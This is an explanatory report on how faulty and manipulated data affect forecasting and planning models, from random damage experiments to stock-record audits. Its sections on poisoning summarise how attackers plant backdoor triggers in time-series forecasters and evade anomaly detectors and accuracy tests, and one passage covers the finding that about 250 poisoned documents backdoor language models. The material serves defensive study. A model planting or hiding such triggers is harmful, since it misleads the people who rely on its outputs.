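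## Experiments that damage data on purpose and measure the model

Experimenters fit a model to records they treat as correct and note its score. Then they add a known amount of one fault, for instance by blanking out a fifth of the temperatures, fit the same kind of model to the damaged records and compare the scores. The difference measures the harm from the fault, though it also depends partly on which rows happened to be damaged.

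Budach and colleagues damaged nine public datasets and measured the effect on fifteen algorithms. Five of the algorithms sort cases into classes, five predict a number, and five group similar cases without any target. The team damaged the data in six ways: blanking out values, putting errors in the features, putting errors in the target, writing the same category in several ways (such as "New York" and "NYC"), adding exact duplicates, and making some classes much rarer than others. They held back a fifth of the data for testing, raised most kinds of damage in steps of ten percentage points, and averaged five runs at each step.

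The classifiers predicted loan repayment, customers leaving a phone company and choice of contraceptive. The other predictive models estimated house prices, film ratings and used-car prices. The results therefore apply to a depot only by analogy. *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025) later extended the study to 19 algorithms, but the results below come from the 2022 version.

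The score for classifiers was F1, which is high only if a model finds most members of a class and is usually right when it names that class. The score for models that predict numbers was R², the share of the variation in the target that the model explains. A model with an R² of 0 does no better than predicting the average every time.

### Gaps do most harm when the model has not seen them before

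Classifiers' scores did not fall significantly when less than 40 percent of the values in their training data were missing. When the gaps were only in the data given to the finished model, scores fell faster and ended below those of a rule that always picks the most common class. Classifiers trained on incomplete data handled new gaps better.

Models that predict numbers lost accuracy wherever the gaps were, but again most when the gaps appeared only after training. Linear regression and ridge regression, a variant that limits extreme coefficients, lost the most accuracy because they multiply the placeholders for missing values by their coefficients. For example, if a carrier's model adds 5 minutes per tonne and someone enters −1,000 for an unknown load, the model subtracts 5,000 minutes. A decision tree, which predicts by a series of yes-or-no splits, would only treat the truck as very light.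 Random forests, which average many such trees, lost accuracy most slowly.

A firm that expects sensors to fail in service therefore has a reason to leave some gaps in the training data. This reasoning depends on the gaps in service resembling those in training, and they do not always, as with the loose sensor plugs.

### Errors in features: sudden drops in training, steady losses in use

Budach and colleagues measured feature accuracy on a scale where 1 means no errors. For categorical features, accuracy is the share of entries that are correct. For numeric features, it is 1 minus the average error divided by the column's mean. Their curves plot the average of the two.

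On the contraceptive dataset, classifiers trained on damaged data performed well until the data's accuracy fell to 0.8. Their performance then declined more steeply, and between 0.4 and 0.2 they began to do worse than always predicting the most common class. On the phone-company data, the performance of the two linear classifiers barely changed over a wide range of damage, then dropped suddenly. On the loan data, a small neural network lost more than 10 percent of its score after slight damage. A manager who sees no loss from moderately bad records can't assume that slightly worse records will also be harmless.

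Errors in the data given to a trained classifier had a more predictable effect. Scores fell roughly in a straight line as the data became less accurate. When the data's accuracy was 0.5, the linear classifiers' scores had dropped by about 10 percent. Budach and colleagues point out that a firm that can estimate the quality of its current data can therefore estimate how much performance it is losing.

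Models that predict numbers did worst when only the new entries had errors, as the carrier's model did when it was fitted on exact weights and then used with carelessly entered ones. When the training data had errors, random forests and ridge regression were the most robust. Plain linear regression failed badly on the house-price data, which had 79 features and only 1,460 houses in total, but ridge regression did not.

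### Wrong targets

Flipping up to 20 percent of the training labels lowered the F1 score of most classifiers by no more than 10 percent. Such errors don't change the best classification rule, but a model still has to learn that rule from a thousand rows that contain them. The neural network and the support vector machine, one of the two linear classifiers, varied most from run to run.

When only the test labels contained errors, 20 percent more wrong labels made a classifier seem as much as about 10 percent worse than it was. When 40 percent of the test labels in the phone-company data were wrong, sound models scored below a rule that always predicts the most common class, so a manager might have scrapped them.

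When the labels in both the training and test sets were damaged, scores fell at first but began to rise again past a certain point as the labels got worse. With two classes and every label reversed, a model learns the reversed labels and scores well because the test labels are reversed too. A maintenance model in this state would pass its test but send mechanics to the healthy machines instead of the faulty ones.

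Errors in numerical targets changed which algorithms did best. On the used-car data, linear and ridge regression hardly lost accuracy, because the random errors in the prices largely averaged out. Decision trees and random forests lost much more, probably because they are flexible enough to follow individual wrong prices. The neural network held up best on the car and house data, but on film ratings it did worse than the average even with clean data. The random forest was the most robust algorithm for data with gaps but not for data with wrong targets, so a planner needs to know which fault her data has before choosing an algorithm for its robustness.

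The other three faults usually mattered less. Duplicates did little harm except in small datasets, where they gave a few rows too much weight. Inconsistent spellings hurt linear regression badly but most classifiers only slightly. Classifiers also did well when the training data had a more even mix of classes than the test data, as can happen when an analyst adds extra failures to a maintenance dataset. But F1 measures only how well a model sorts cases, not how accurately it estimates risk. A model fitted to half failures and half healthy parts will overstate the risk of failure in a workshop where 1 percent of parts fail, unless the analyst corrects for the change.

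### Label errors across more datasets

Gupta, Patel and colleagues at IBM (2021), in *Data Quality Toolkit*, tested a single level of damage on more datasets. They added random errors to 10 percent of the labels in 41 public datasets and measured the effect on a system that selects and fits a classifier automatically. Performance fell by more than 1 percent on 25 datasets and by more than 4 percent on 8 of those, with a worst drop of 11 percent.

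Gupta and colleagues do not say whether the test labels stayed clean in this experiment, but they probably did. If a two-class model is right 90 percent of the time and a tenth of the test labels are flipped, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent, a loss of 8 points with no damage to the model. The drop was 4 percent or less on 33 of the 41 datasets.

*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) adds more realistic kinds of label errors. It covers 17 datasets of images, text, tables and time series, with error rates of 0, 2, 10 and 40 percent. Uniform errors are equally likely in every case. Class-dependent errors depend on the true label, as when mechanics miss failures more often than they report ones that didn't happen. Instance-dependent errors depend on the features, as when mechanics misjudge one type of machine more often than others.

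The table averages the published F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for six tabular and five time-series datasets whose labels were not cleaned. The published scores were already averaged over error rates and models.

| Added label errors | Tabular data | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 58.0 |
| Uniform | 86.5 | 51.9 |
| Class-dependent | 85.6 | 44.4 |
| Instance-dependent | 84.9 | 47.7 |

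A fourth type, asymmetric errors, gave results close to those for uniform errors. Goswami and colleagues conclude that most classifiers were reasonably robust, because cleaning the labels made little difference. This is weak evidence, since failed cleaning would also make little difference. The averages support their conclusion for tables but much less for time series, the form that sensor readings take. Individual results are also inconsistent. On a heartbeat dataset, for example, models scored slightly higher with uniform errors than without them.

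This version of F1 weights each class by its size, so it can hide damage to a rare class. On the card fraud data, models scored at least 99.6 whichever type of error the data contained. In a workshop with 100 failures in 10,000 part-months, a model that never predicted a failure would score 98.5.

### Removing errors instead of adding them

According to Budach and colleagues, Li and colleagues built the CleanML benchmark by taking datasets with real errors, cleaning the training data, and measuring whether classification improved. The errors were missing values, outliers, duplicates, inconsistencies and wrong labels. Dealing with missing values and wrong labels was more likely to help, while removing duplicates and inconsistencies was more likely to have little effect. These results agree with the experiments that added faults, and are stronger evidence for operational data because the errors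 were real.

Experiments that clean real data have a different weakness, because the cleaning may miss errors or delete good rows, whereas an experimenter who adds errors can remove them all. Li's team found that the result also depended on the cleaning method. Neutatz and colleagues noted that most benchmark datasets contain few real errors, and that these hardly affect the models even without cleaning. Budach and colleagues give this as their reason for adding artificial errors.

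Goswami and colleagues show that automatic cleaning can make models much worse. One method, Confident Learning, flags a label as wrong when a model gives it a low probability, and the benchmark then deletes the flagged rows. On the six tabular datasets with no added errors, this cut the average score from 89.4 to 76.3. SimiFeat, which compares each label with those of similar cases, was the best at finding errors and did far less harm. But with instance-dependent errors, the tabular average was still slightly lower with its cleaning (84.7) than without (84.9). The benchmark's light tuning may have put some methods at a disadvantage. Still, a firm that cleans its maintenance labels this way should check that it isn't deleting the unusual failures it most needs to predict.

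Cleaning can also make the training data differ from the data a model is used on. *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* (2025) reports on more than 6,000 regression models, some of which had training and test data cleaned in different ways. These mismatches meaningfully affected performance, sometimes improving the test score, and could change which model an analyst would choose.

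### Recovering hidden demand at an online grocer

The closest experiment to a real planning problem uses records from Dingdong, a Chinese online grocer. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) publishes hourly sales for 50,000 store-product combinations, covering 863 perishable products in 898 stores from March to June 2024. The warehouse system tracked stock by the hour, so each hour is marked as in stock or out of stock. This separates true zeros, when the product was available but nobody bought it, from censored ones, when there was none to buy.

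After Dingdong restocked at 6 a.m., fewer than 2 percent of its products were usually out of stock, but by 8 p.m. the share reached 26 percent. Discounts and rain also made stockouts more common. The missing demand was therefore concentrated in the evening and in periods of heavy buying rather than spread randomly.

Wang and colleagues first fill in the hidden demand and then fit a forecasting model to the result. For each hour,

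demand = s × recorded sales + (1 − s) × estimated demand,

where s is 1 if the product was in stock and 0 if it was not. The estimates come from a model that uses sales in other hours, discounts, weather and the calendar.

Nobody can check these estimates against the true demand during a stockout, so Wang and colleagues hid sales from hours when the product was in stock, imitating the pattern of real stockouts. They then had several models estimate the hidden sales. TimesNet, a neural network that looks for repeating cycles, did best. Its absolute errors added up to 27.6 percent of the hidden sales, and its estimated total was 1.4 percent too high. Another network, SAITS, recovered about 40 percent of the hidden sales. TimesNet may be less accurate for real stockouts, which often happen because demand is unusually high.

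As a second check, the team measured the correlation between demand and the share of time a product was out of stock. In the raw sales it was −0.57, because products can't sell while they are out of stock. After the team used TimesNet to recover the hidden demand, it was 0.07, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of success. But if discounts raise both demand and stockouts, the true correlation may well be positive, so a value near zero does not prove that the model found all the hidden demand.

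The final test was a forecast for the next seven days. The table shows results for the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network that can account for planned discounts and expected weather. Error is the sum of the absolute differences between forecast and actual sales, as a share of actual sales. Bias is the net over- or underestimate.

| Products | Demand record used for training | Error (%) | Bias (%) |
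|---|---|---|---|
| All | Raw sales | 31.75 | −7.37 |
| All | Recovered with TimesNet | 29.02 | +2.58 |
| All | Recovered with iTransformer | 29.26 | +0.57 |
| High sellers | Raw sales | 27.95 | −11.46 |
| High sellers | Recovered with TimesNet | 23.03 | +0.87 |
| High sellers | Recovered with iTransformer | 23.66 | +0.87 |
| Low sellers | Raw sales | 37.04 | −1.72 |
| Low sellers | Recovered with TimesNet | 37.33 | +7.78 |
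| Low sellers | Recovered with iTransformer | 37.04 | +0.17 |

Across all products, recovery removed most of the bias but less than a tenth of the error. Most of the remaining error presumably comes from normal variation in demand, which better records can't remove. Recovery helped forecasts for high sellers the most. For low sellers, it did not reduce the error, and with TimesNet it replaced a small underestimate with a larger overestimate. Spare-parts depots could have the same problem, since most of their items sell rarely.

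Using TimesNet's recovered demand improved a simple average of past sales in similar conditions about as much as it improved the neural network. The average's error fell from 31.97 to 29.79 percent, and its bias went from −10.50 to +1.39 percent. In this test, correcting the sales record improved forecasts more than changing the forecasting model did. With raw sales, the errors of the three forecasting models Wang and colleagues tried were within half a percentage point of each other.

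The study scored the forecasts only on periods without stockouts, to avoid rewarding a forecast for matching censored sales. But this leaves out many of the busiest periods, so the raw forecast's true shortfall is probably larger than 7.37 percent. Recorded sales can also overstate demand for a product when a similar one has sold out, because some customers switch to it. The study measured forecasts, not orders, so it does not show how many stockouts or how much food spoilage better records would have prevented.

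### Faults that cluster, and models that arrive already trained

Budach and colleagues added faults at random, one kind at a time, and Gupta and colleagues also used random label errors. Faults in real operations can be very different, as with Dingdong's evening stockouts, and the same number of errors can do much more harm in some parts of the data than in others.

Suppose ten workshops of equal size label parts as "failed" or "healthy", and a tenth of all labels are wrong. These errors may do little harm if they are spread evenly. But if one workshop swaps the two codes and the other nine make no mistakes, a model that uses the workshop as a feature learns the reverse rule for that site. Its overall accuracy is 10 percentage points lower than it should be, and every prediction at that site is wrong. The mechanics there have good reason to ignore the model, even though its company-wide score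 still looks respectable.

A second experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests how errors that cluster among hard cases may affect models. They added training cases close to, or beyond, the boundary between classes, equal to 20 percent of the data. Performance fell by more than 4 percent on 12 of 25 datasets, and by 15 percent on the worst. That is a larger share of datasets than the 8 of 41 with random label errors, but the amount of damage was twice as large and the datasets differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

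Faults also occur together. When a temperature sensor fails, the mechanic may have to guess the failure code, so the rows with missing temperatures also have the least reliable labels. Experiments that add gaps and label errors separately don't measure their combined effect, which may differ from the sum of the two losses.

The older experiments also fitted a new model to each damaged dataset. A pretrained model is already fitted to many other tables or time series, and a planner may use it without refitting it to her own records. None of the tabular or time-series classifiers that Goswami and colleagues tested was a general-purpose model of this kind. If such a model forecasts demand from the last year of sales, stockouts in that year make its input too low but don't change its parameters. Filling in the missing demand would therefore improve the next forecast without any refitting.

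## Experiments and cases in which someone manipulates the data

Random errors partly cancel out, but an attacker chooses which records to falsify and in which direction, so the same number of errors can do much more harm. The false records must also pass any checks the firm runs.

Suppose a carrier has records for 100 trucks. Their loads run from 2 to 18 tonnes, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. Unloading takes 20 minutes plus 5 minutes per tonne, so the times run from 30 to 110 minutes. Someone then adds five false records, each showing an 18-tonne load unloaded in 30 minutes. Both numbers fall within the existing ranges, so checking the range of each column won't catch them. Unloading 18 tonnes takes 110 minutes, so each false time is 80 minutes too short.

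When the analyst fits a line by least squares, the false records change its slope by

sum of (distance from average load × error) / sum of (distance from average load)²,

where both sums run over all 105 records and the honest ones have an error of zero. The result is −3,048 / 1,905 = −1.6, so the model learns 3.4 minutes per tonne instead of 5. It now predicts 94 minutes for an 18-tonne truck that will need 110.

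Five errors of 80 minutes in random directions, on trucks with typical loads, would usually move the slope up or down by about 0.4. The same errors on trucks with exactly the average load would not move it. The attacker's records move the slope about four times as far because they are all at one end of the range of loads and all shift it in the same direction.

Smaller errors are harder to detect, but the number needed rises quickly. If each false time is only 20 minutes too short, the attacker needs 80 false records to change the slope as much as the original five did. A check on minutes per tonne would catch those five at once in a log as tidy as this one. They would be harder to spot in a real log, where a jammed door or a missing forklift can add an hour.

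### Attacks that lower accuracy everywhere

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) describe *Manipulating Machine Learning* as the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. They distinguish availability attacks, which worsen predictions in general until the model is useless, from integrity attacks, such as backdoors, which change only particular predictions. Their experiments cover only availability attacks.

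The team used three public datasets to train models that predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each and added false ones until these made up 4 to 20 percent of the training data. Every false value stayed within the range of the real ones. Mathematically, the attack leads to the same kind of record as in the carrier's log, far from the true line and near the edge of the permitted range.

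In the worst case, poisoning raised the mean squared error to 156 times that of the unpoisoned model, making the typical error about 12 times as large. For half of the patients, one type of model changed its predicted warfarin dose by 139 percent when a fifth of the training data was poisoned, and by 75 percent when 8 percent was poisoned. The attacks did less damage to the loan model, which fitted its data poorly even before the poisoning.

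The strongest attacks required detailed knowledge of how the firm trained its model. A cruder attack required little more than the averages and spreads of the training data. It was usually weaker but sometimes worked as well. An employee or supplier who can see a typical extract from the log might therefore know enough to carry out the cruder attack.

Standard robust statistics offered limited protection because they reduce the influence of records that look like outliers, and Jagielski and colleagues could generate false records with the same averages and correlations as the real ones. Their own defence, TRIM, fits a model, keeps only the records closest to it, and repeats both steps until the selection stops changing. In the carrier's log, the five false records lie 64 minutes from the poisoned line, and the real ones are all within 16 minutes of it. TRIM would discard the false records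 and recover the slope of 5. In most of the team's experiments, TRIM brought the error to within 1 percent of the unpoisoned model's.

TRIM has two weaknesses for a depot or workshop. The analyst has to tell it how many records to discard, which she will rarely know. It also discards the records that fit worst, which in maintenance data may be the rare failures. Automatic label cleaning had a similar problem in the experiments by Goswami and colleagues, where it made tabular models much worse. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) tested another defence on 26 datasets and concluded that it effectively mitigated the attacks they considered. However, an attacker who knows the defence may choose different records.

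People notice an availability attack, which is a drawback for the attacker. A model that is off by 16 minutes for heavy trucks will annoy the dock crew within days, and the carrier will probably refit or replace it.

### Why routine tests miss a backdoor

To plant a backdoor in a forecasting model, an attacker alters the historical data so that a short, unremarkable pattern in the readings, called the trigger, is repeatedly followed by a false outcome. The model learns this connection as it would learn a real one. To use the backdoor, the attacker must later get the trigger into the current readings, so he needs access twice. Other attacks, such as the one in *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026), leave the training data alone and disturb only the inputs of a finished model.

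Suppose a depot tests its demand model on a year of held-back weeks. If the trigger occurs in none of them, the backdoor has no effect on the score. If the held-back weeks come from the same altered log, some may contain the trigger followed by the false demand, and predicting that demand improves the model's score.

### Backdoors in forecasting models, 2024 to 2026

In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to extend backdoors to forecasts of several related series at once, such as the readings of neighbouring traffic sensors. They used three datasets of road traffic, one of weather and one from electricity transformers. Their three neural networks forecast the next 12 time steps from the previous 12.

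The attack altered 30 percent of the series at 3 percent of the points in time. These figures may understate its extent, because Lin and colleagues overwrote eleven steps at each chosen point, four with the trigger and the next seven with the false outcome. Up to a tenth of all values could therefore change, depending on how far the altered stretches overlap. On one traffic dataset, the attack still worked at half that rate.

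The table gives average errors for the three networks. The last two columns show how far the forecasts were from the attacker's chosen outcome, so a low number means the attack succeeded. For the unpoisoned models, this distance is calculated from ordinary inputs.

| Dataset | Normal error, unpoisoned | Normal error, poisoned | Distance from attacker's outcome, unpoisoned | Distance from attacker's outcome, poisoned and triggered |
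|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
| Transformers (ETTm1) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

On three of the five datasets, the poisoned models forecast normal inputs slightly or clearly better than the unpoisoned ones, so a manager comparing accuracy before and after would have no reason to suspect anything. On the traffic data, the triggered forecasts missed the outcome the attacker wanted by about as much as an ordinary forecast misses actual traffic.

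Lin and colleagues also found that false patterns took hold most easily at times when the model already predicted badly. This makes them harder to spot when checking records by eye, because an odd reading stands out less on a chaotic day than on a quiet one.

The team tested whether two anomaly detectors, which learn the patterns in normal data and flag departures from them, could find the altered stretches. They scored the detectors by the chance that an altered stretch was rated more suspicious than a normal one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The scores were between 0.50 and 0.65.

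In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked longer forecasts, of 96 to 720 steps. Their attacker is more powerful because it is the outside firm that trains the model on the victim's data, so it can change the training procedure as well as the records. This fits a company that outsources its modelling to a dishonest contractor, but not one whose supplier merely falsifies delivery times.

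The experiments tested six types of model on seven datasets covering electricity, weather and exchange rates. By default, the attack poisoned 10 percent of the training samples. When the input contained the trigger, the poisoned models' forecasts were an average distance of 0.29 from the outcome the attacker wanted, compared with 0.72 for unpoisoned models. The average error on clean inputs rose by only 0.7 percent. The attack still worked with 1 percent of the samples poisoned.

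Xiang and colleagues ran the older BACKTIME attack on the same long forecasts and found that it barely moved them; the average distance was 0.67. They stood to benefit if a competing attack looked weak, but the result suggests that a backdoor built for one kind of forecast may fail on another. They also found the older attack easier to detect than Lin and colleagues had. On three electricity datasets, the detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.80 against it. Against the new attack, they stayed close to chance in most cases. The same detectors scored 0.63 to 1.00 on a crude change that shifted readings by three standard deviations, so they could detect some manipulation.

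The same study tested ways of removing a backdoor from a finished model. The percentages below show how much of the trigger's effect each method removed, as a range across three datasets.

| Defence | With 10 percent of the training data, clean | With 50 percent of the training data, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning: delete the parts of one layer that are least active on clean data | 12–34 | 12–34 |
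| Fine-tuning: continue training on clean data | 29–65 | 86–95 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 30–75 | 62–98 |

Accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to normal under all three defences, so the victim could not use it to check whether the backdoor was gone. The defences also require the victim to have clean data, which it does when a contractor did the poisoning. If someone has altered a depot's own log, the depot cannot remove the backdoor by fine-tuning until it knows which part of the log is reliable.

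In both of these attacks, the false outcome begins at the start of the forecast. Liu, Liu and colleagues removed that restriction in *Beyond Immediate Activation* (January 2026). In their attack, the trigger also determines when the false outcome begins, and the delay can differ from one series to the next. In a depot, an odd reading this week might lower the forecast for a week next month, and a planner investigating that forecast would have little reason to connect it to the reading.

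Liu and colleagues again altered 30 percent of the series at 3 percent of the points in time, on five datasets of traffic, weather and transformer readings. Their attacker knows the training data but not which model the victim will fit. On the weather data, the better of their two versions produced forecasts that were on average 3.5 away from the outcome the attacker wanted, compared with 23.2 for BACKTIME. On the PEMS03 traffic data the gap was much smaller, 17.2 compared with 22.0.

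The extra control over timing sometimes made forecasts from clean inputs less accurate. The version that did best on the weather data had an average error of 15.6 on clean inputs, compared with 10.7 for BACKTIME, and a careful test might reveal the difference. The main comparison includes no unpoisoned model, so the total loss of accuracy is unclear. One anomaly detector scored close to 0.5 on the altered traffic data. The main experiments do not include pruning or fine-tuning, so the evidence on removing backdoors from forecasting models comes from Xiang and colleagues and covers only one type of network.

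### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably. For language models, these results challenge the idea that a longer history is safer, which all of the studies above suggest by measuring poison as a share of the data.

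Unlike the language models, the carrier's straight line is distorted less when there is more honest data. With honest records from 1,000 trucks instead of 100, the same five false records lower the slope by 0.2 instead of 1.6. All trucks share one slope, so every honest record counteracts the false ones. A plausible explanation for the language models is that ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it doesn't contradict the poisoned documents.

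Forecasting models probably don't behave like the language models here. A trigger made of sensor readings has to look normal to escape detection, so a longer clean history may contain similar readings followed by normal outcomes, which would weaken the false connection. Many planning models are also too simple to store a rare exception. The forecasting experiments above don't settle the question, because Lin and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues varied the poisoned share of a fixed history, which changes both the share and the number of false records. A proper test would hold the number of false records fixed and lengthen the history.

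Even if the finding did carry over, 250 would not be a small number for most planners. It is a tiny share of a language model's training text, but it would be 2.5 percent of the workshop's 10,000 part-months, and someone would have to falsify all 250.

### Manipulation outside the laboratory

The forecasting attacks all used public benchmark data, and the three papers on them describe no confirmed poisoning of a logistics model in service. The papers show that such an attack is possible and that common checks could miss it, but not how often it happens. A case would also be hard to confirm, because the victim would need to find altered records and show that someone altered them on purpose and that they had changed the model.

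The data manipulation that carriers and suppliers are known to face is usually done for some purpose other than disrupting planning models, but it makes them less reliable as a side effect. Ship positions are a good example. Large ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity and position by radio, and they get the position from satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so positions go missing or become erratic. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, so a ship may broadcast a wrong position without its crew intending to. Some crews also broadcast false positions deliberately, for example to hide a visit to a port under sanctions.

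In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. The maritime data company Windward said interference with the ship's satellite navigation probably caused the accident. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day with disrupted signals in and around the Gulf. Two tankers, the Front Eagle and the Adalynn, collided off the United Arab Emirates that month. The Emirati authorities pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships, although interference was an obvious possible cause.

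Arrival-time models use the same position reports. Suppose a ship is 240 nautical miles from port and travels at 12 knots, so it will arrive in 20 hours. If spoofing makes it appear 60 miles closer, the model predicts 15 hours, and a dock crew waits five hours for the ship. That error ends when the true position returns. But if the false track stays in the training data, the next model trains on a ship that appears to have covered the last 180 miles at 9 knots, and it may predict that other ships will slow down on that approach.

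Deleting every suspicious track removes these false speeds but leaves too few examples of the long delays that a planner most needs to foresee. This is because interference is concentrated around conflicts, where ships also wait, divert and travel in convoy. The gaps in the data are then related to what the model is meant to predict, as with the engines that destroy their sensors when they fail.

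Armed forces jam satellite signals mostly to stop drones and missiles, and seldom to poison data. They therefore make little effort to keep the resulting ship positions looking normal, and ships that appear on land or jump 100 miles in a minute are easy to filter out. A captain who hides a port call has a strong reason to broadcast a believable track, which is harder to detect.

### Buyers who order more than they need

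The rationing game is an early and well-understood case of manipulated planning data. When a product is scarce and the supplier divides it in proportion to orders, buyers order more than they need. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) identifies this as one of four reasons why orders swing more widely than the sales behind them.

Suppose three depots each need 300 seals, but the supplier has only 600 and divides them in proportion to orders. If all three order honestly, each gets 200. If one orders 600, it accounts for half of the 1,200 ordered and gets its full 300, while the others get 150 each. The others learn from this and order 600 too. Each depot then gets 200 again, but the supplier's log shows demand for 1,800 seals when the true need is 900.

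A model fitted to that log will forecast twice the real demand. If the supplier expands production to meet that forecast, the shortage ends, the depots cancel their surplus orders, and the supplier is left with unsold stock. A companion article by Lee and colleagues, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), describes how Hewlett-Packard rationed one of its LaserJet printers. Orders surged, managers could not tell which were real, and many resellers cancelled theirs when the rationing ended.

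During a shortage, the depot's record of seals issued understates demand because unmet requests are missing from it, while the supplier's record of orders overstates demand because the orders are inflated. Averaging the two would give the true figure only by luck. TRIM would not help either, because it needs most of the records to have not been manipulated, and in a bad shortage most of the orders may be inflated.

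The depots inflate their orders to get seals, not to corrupt a model. But when a supplier allocates stock using a forecast that learns from orders, inflated orders also shift the forecast in the depot's favour, which is hard to distinguish from poisoning. Lee and colleagues suggest allocating scarce stock by past sales instead of current orders, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. However, a depot that kept running out before the shortage would then get too little, because its past sales were lower than its needs.

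## What audits of records and models in use have found

Auditors can check a stock record by counting what is on the shelf, so they know more about errors in stock records than in most other planning data. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) compared nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one US retailer with physical counts and found that 65 percent were wrong. The average error was five units, or about 35 percent of the average stock on the shelf.

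Later audits found similar results. Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, checked about 140,000 records from 11 shops of a British grocer and found errors in 64.7 percent. Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025), in *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*, reported that retailers usually have inaccurate records for 50 to 70 percent of items. The British audit counted a record as wrong even if it was off by one unit. About a sixth of the errors were that small, and excluding those errors, more than half of the records were still wrong.

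The direction of an error matters to a planner. If the recorded stock is higher than the real stock, the system orders too late and the shelf may empty. If it is lower, the system orders too early and the shop ends up with too much. In the British shops, 39.4 percent of the records were too high and 25.3 percent too low. Most measures of record accuracy don't show this difference. Glock and his co-authors found 47 uses of such measures in 37 papers, and only 9 of them showed the direction of the error.

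DeHoratius and Raman found larger errors for items that sold in large numbers, and smaller errors for expensive items and where the retailer counted stock more often. In the British shops, an item with 1 percent more stock had an error about 0.5 percent larger. Errors were also larger for perishable items and those that staff restocked often, and slightly smaller for items on promotion, perhaps because staff check those displays more carefully. Models that use these records therefore tend to have the worst data on the items that staff and customers handle most.

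### How a wrong stock record creates false zeros

Researchers use the term "inventory freezing" for cases where the bin is empty but the recorded stock stays too high to trigger a reorder. For example, if someone takes the last three seals from a depot without signing for them, the computer still shows three. The system reorders when the recorded stock falls to two, but nobody can draw a seal from an empty bin, so the record stays at three. Week after week, the log shows seals available and no demand.

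If mechanics need two seals a week and the record freezes for 10 weeks out of 26, the log shows 32 seals used in half a year, or 1.2 a week, almost 40 percent below the true need. The methods that recovered hidden demand at the online grocer Dingdong would not help, because they rely on the stock record to distinguish weeks when no seals were needed from weeks when none were available, and this record shows stock in all ten empty weeks.

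A physical count corrects the stock record but not the demand history. A storekeeper who finds three seals missing does not learn when they disappeared, so an analyst cannot tell which zeros in the demand history to remove from the training data.

A report by ECR Group, an industry body, suggests that long spells without stock are common. At one of the seven European retailers in its study, 2,402 items, or 8.8 percent of those tracked, had no physical stock and no sales throughout an experiment with repeated counts. The report discusses these items as a case of freezing, though the retailer may have been phasing some of them out.

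Long runs of zero sales can help find frozen records. Rekik and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chuang and others used such runs to decide when to send staff to check eight products. They found that the checks increased sales. The method works best for items that sell often. If customers arrive independently and buy two units a day on average, the chance of five days without a sale is about 1 in 22,000. For a spare part that the depot needs once a month on average, the chance of a month without demand is 37 percent, so a gap of that length gives little reason to check the shelf.

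The same retailer let ECR Group's researchers track how its records changed after a count. Staff corrected all the records once, then counted repeatedly without correcting them again. The share of records that were too high kept growing, while the share that were too low stayed fairly stable. According to the report, this is because stolen and spoiled goods are permanently lost, whereas misplaced goods often turn up again.

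Corrections to stock records can create errors. For example, an employee who cannot find an item may set its recorded stock to zero when it is behind a pallet. At this retailer, larger manual adjustments were associated with larger errors. Rekik and colleagues also cite a 1960 study by Rinehart, which traced around 80 percent of discrepancies to the procedures for correcting them.

### What happens to sales after a full count

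Rekik and colleagues studied how wrong stock records affect sales in two similar city-centre shops, one of which, chosen by a coin toss, counted its entire stock. They compared sales of 5,657 items that both shops sold over the two months before the count and the two months after. Average sales per item fell from £3.96 to £3.67 in the shop that counted and from £4.21 to £3.53 in the other. Because the fall was about £0.40 smaller in the first shop, the team estimated that the count made sales there 11 percent higher than they would otherwise have been.

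The two shops had similar sales trends before the count, which supports the estimate. But the comparison includes only one pair, so roadworks outside the second shop could have produced the same result.

Rekik and colleagues attribute the entire gain to items whose recorded stock had been too high. This would fit the freezing explanation, since a count makes the system reorder exactly those items. But they compare these items' sales after the count with those of other items, without adjusting for any earlier difference. In the 11-shop data, items with higher sales tended to have records that were too high, so part of the difference may have existed before the count. The overall estimate of 11 percent does not have this problem.

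ECR Group's larger study found smaller gains and attributed them differently. Shops at the seven retailers sold 4 to 8 percent more after counting their stock than matched shops that did not count. Sales rose both for items whose recorded stock had been too high and for items whose recorded stock had been too low. According to the report, counting helped the items recorded too low because staff who see a recorded stock of zero don't search the backroom, so the goods never reach the shelf.

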